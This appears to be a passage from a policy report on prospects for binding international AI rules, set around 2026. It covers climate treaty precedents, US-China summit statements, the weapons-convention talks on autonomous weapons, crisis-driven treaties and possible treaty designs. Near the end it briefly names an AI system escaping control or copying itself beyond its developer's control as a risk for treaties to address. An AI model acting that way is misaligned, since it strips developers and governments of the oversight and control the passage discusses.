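Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and must report on it, but has no legal duty to reach it. The agreement's compliance committee must act in a "non-punitive" way. Almost every country joined. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would still lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, against a goal of well below 2°C.

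There is only modest evidence that penalties kept countries out of the Kyoto Protocol or made them leave. In July 1997, years before the penalties were settled, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Canada seems to have left mainly because the target itself had become expensive to meet. The Paris Agreement has no such penalties, yet the United States left it in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

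Kyoto also introduced deeper commitments and penalties at the same time, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. The countries that stayed for the whole first commitment period all met their targets, but some did so by buying credits, and several former communist countries had little to do because their economies had shrunk after 1990.

### What governments wanted in 2026

In 2026, the US government agreed to talk about restraint but opposed rules that others could apply to it. In May it said it would work with China on AI guardrails, but a month later The Next Web (2026) found that few details had emerged. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

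Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails, but that the United States had tightened limits on advanced chip exports to China just before the meeting. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Yet at the same summit Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

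These positions are less contradictory than they look. An understanding between two presidents leaves each free to interpret it and to walk away, which a treaty body would not allow. The United States has the most to gain from staying outside such a body.

China's proposals are more supportive of international institutions but have required little of any state. Its premier announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, a year before the signing in Shanghai. The Next Web describes a wider effort that includes helping developing countries with technology and talent, supporting the UN's leading role, and cooperating through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, in both of which China is prominent. This effort gives poorer countries reasons to join, but it doesn't show whether China would accept inspectors in its own data centres, and Wilkinson and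 colleagues doubt that it would.

Many other governments care more about access to AI than about limits on it. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that participants at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July discussed the risks of a widening gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else. Wilkinson and colleagues think this worry has reduced support for strict rules, because countries without frontier developers depend on American or Chinese technology. Philippe Metzger, who heads a technical standards body, said in Tech Policy Press's *Can the United Nations bring the world together on AI* that consensus had become much harder to reach in a more fragmented world.

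### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments came closest to negotiating a new binding AI rule in November 2026, over weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The forum was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties and five protocols on particular weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

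Before the conference, on 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for negotiations on an instrument; the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). An instrument need not be binding, however. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding one, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. At the conference itself, the group counted 98 that supported or were open to one. The three figures cover different groups of states, so the decline is only weak evidence that support shrinks as commitments become more binding.

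Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed talks on a binding protocol, with a draft due by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a sympathiser with the treaty's supporters, describes how the proposal was weakened on the last night. First, "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions had been removed.

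The compromise gives an expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft a text, and leaves the decision on its legal form until the end. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", and the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. There will at least be a draft to negotiate over, but either power can block it again in 2028.

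This failure is weak evidence of how states view penalties, because the dispute was about whether to begin writing binding rules at all. Some powerful states object to that first step, well before courts or sanctions come up.

### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that better summits will not break this deadlock, and that rapid progress may become feasible only when an AI crisis makes inaction too damaging. The crisis might be a financial collapse, a misused autonomous weapon or an AI system that escapes control. They want governments to prepare for one by drafting treaties, agreeing on red lines, and giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies.

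Crises have led governments to agree on new rules, sometimes quickly. They adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and the 1963 test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Basel III banking standards.

Crises have often produced quick agreements, but without international penalties. The Chernobyl conventions deal with warning and assistance, and the broader 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety relies on peer review. Basel III is soft law that national regulators enforce. The 1963 test ban covered only tests that could be monitored without inspectors.

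The terrorist attacks of September 2001 are an exception. Seventeen days later, the Security Council ordered every UN member to criminalise the financing of terrorism. The great powers had a common enemy, and the order mostly restrained private groups. An AI disaster caused by terrorists might lead to something similar. But if the United States blamed China for a disaster, or the reverse, the AI race could just as easily speed up. The two governments spent the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic accusing each other, and Wilkinson and colleagues themselves treat the pandemic as a warning.

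The leaders' statements of autumn 2026 also suggest that some movement is possible without a disaster, though so far only towards soft commitments. The preparations seem worthwhile either way, because a treaty text, a chip registry and a tested method of inspection would be useful in ordinary negotiations, and nobody could build the registry or develop the inspection method in the weeks after a crisis.

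### Routes to binding rules

One option is to start with a few states and let membership grow. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began with 23 countries and weak enforcement. Its members strengthened enforcement only in the 1990s, when they had far more trade to protect, by creating the World Trade Organization, which now has 166 members.

An AI club would have to be fairly large from the start. Suppose that membership in the model above is worth 100 when the treaty covers all frontier AI capacity, and proportionately less when it covers only part. With a penalty of 100 and a 5 per cent risk of mistakes, joining is worthwhile once the treaty covers a quarter of capacity. With a penalty of 600, it must cover half. The United States hosts most AI supercomputers, according to an estimate that Wilkinson and colleagues cite, so a club without it could probably attract members only if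 its penalties were modest.

The club would also need benefits it could deny to outsiders. A compute cap makes everyone safer, including countries that don't sign, so safety alone gives those countries little reason to join. Access to advanced chips would be a better incentive. The American-led partnership Pax Silica could in theory offer that access, but China would see a club built on it as an alliance against China.

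States that favour a ban on autonomous weapons could form a different kind of club, and Løvold thinks they will now have to look elsewhere. The landmine ban is a precedent. When the conventional weapons talks failed to produce a ban in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write one separately. Within fourteen months 122 had signed, and more than 160 eventually joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, decided to leave. Such a treaty can change what most countries consider acceptable, but its members will find it hard to keep to military limits that a dangerous neighbour rejects.

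The second route is a framework treaty with later protocols. States adopted the Montreal Protocol two years after the Vienna ozone convention, but they have not added a protocol to the conventional weapons convention since 2003. The Council of Europe's AI convention still needs four more ratifications to enter into force.

Voting rules partly explain why treaties develop differently after the first protocol. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the decision binds all parties. The same rule would let parties to an AI treaty lower its compute cap as algorithms improved, without waiting years for ratification. But a US government that refuses to cede authority over AI would be very unlikely to accept a rule that let other countries outvote it. Drafters might have to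 choose between a consensus rule that stalls updates to the treaty and a majority rule that keeps the United States out.

The remaining route is a binding rule on one narrow danger. In 1995 the parties to the conventional weapons convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The rule was easy to accept because no army depended on these lasers yet, so states gave up little. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the statement Bessent described would extend that idea to other military decisions. Turning either into a treaty would be a small legal step, but verification would be very hard because an outsider can't see whether a person or a program approved a strike.

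A narrow rule has better prospects where neither the United States nor China wants the dangerous capability itself. Autonomous weapons are a fairly narrow subject, but narrowness did not help there because the United States and Russia want to keep their options open. AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons is a more plausible candidate, and so is an AI system that copies itself beyond its developer's control. Rules on these would fall well short of a compute cap, but they could still require joint testing of models and shared incident reports. That would give American and Chinese experts a reason to start working within the same system before either government had to decide about penalties.
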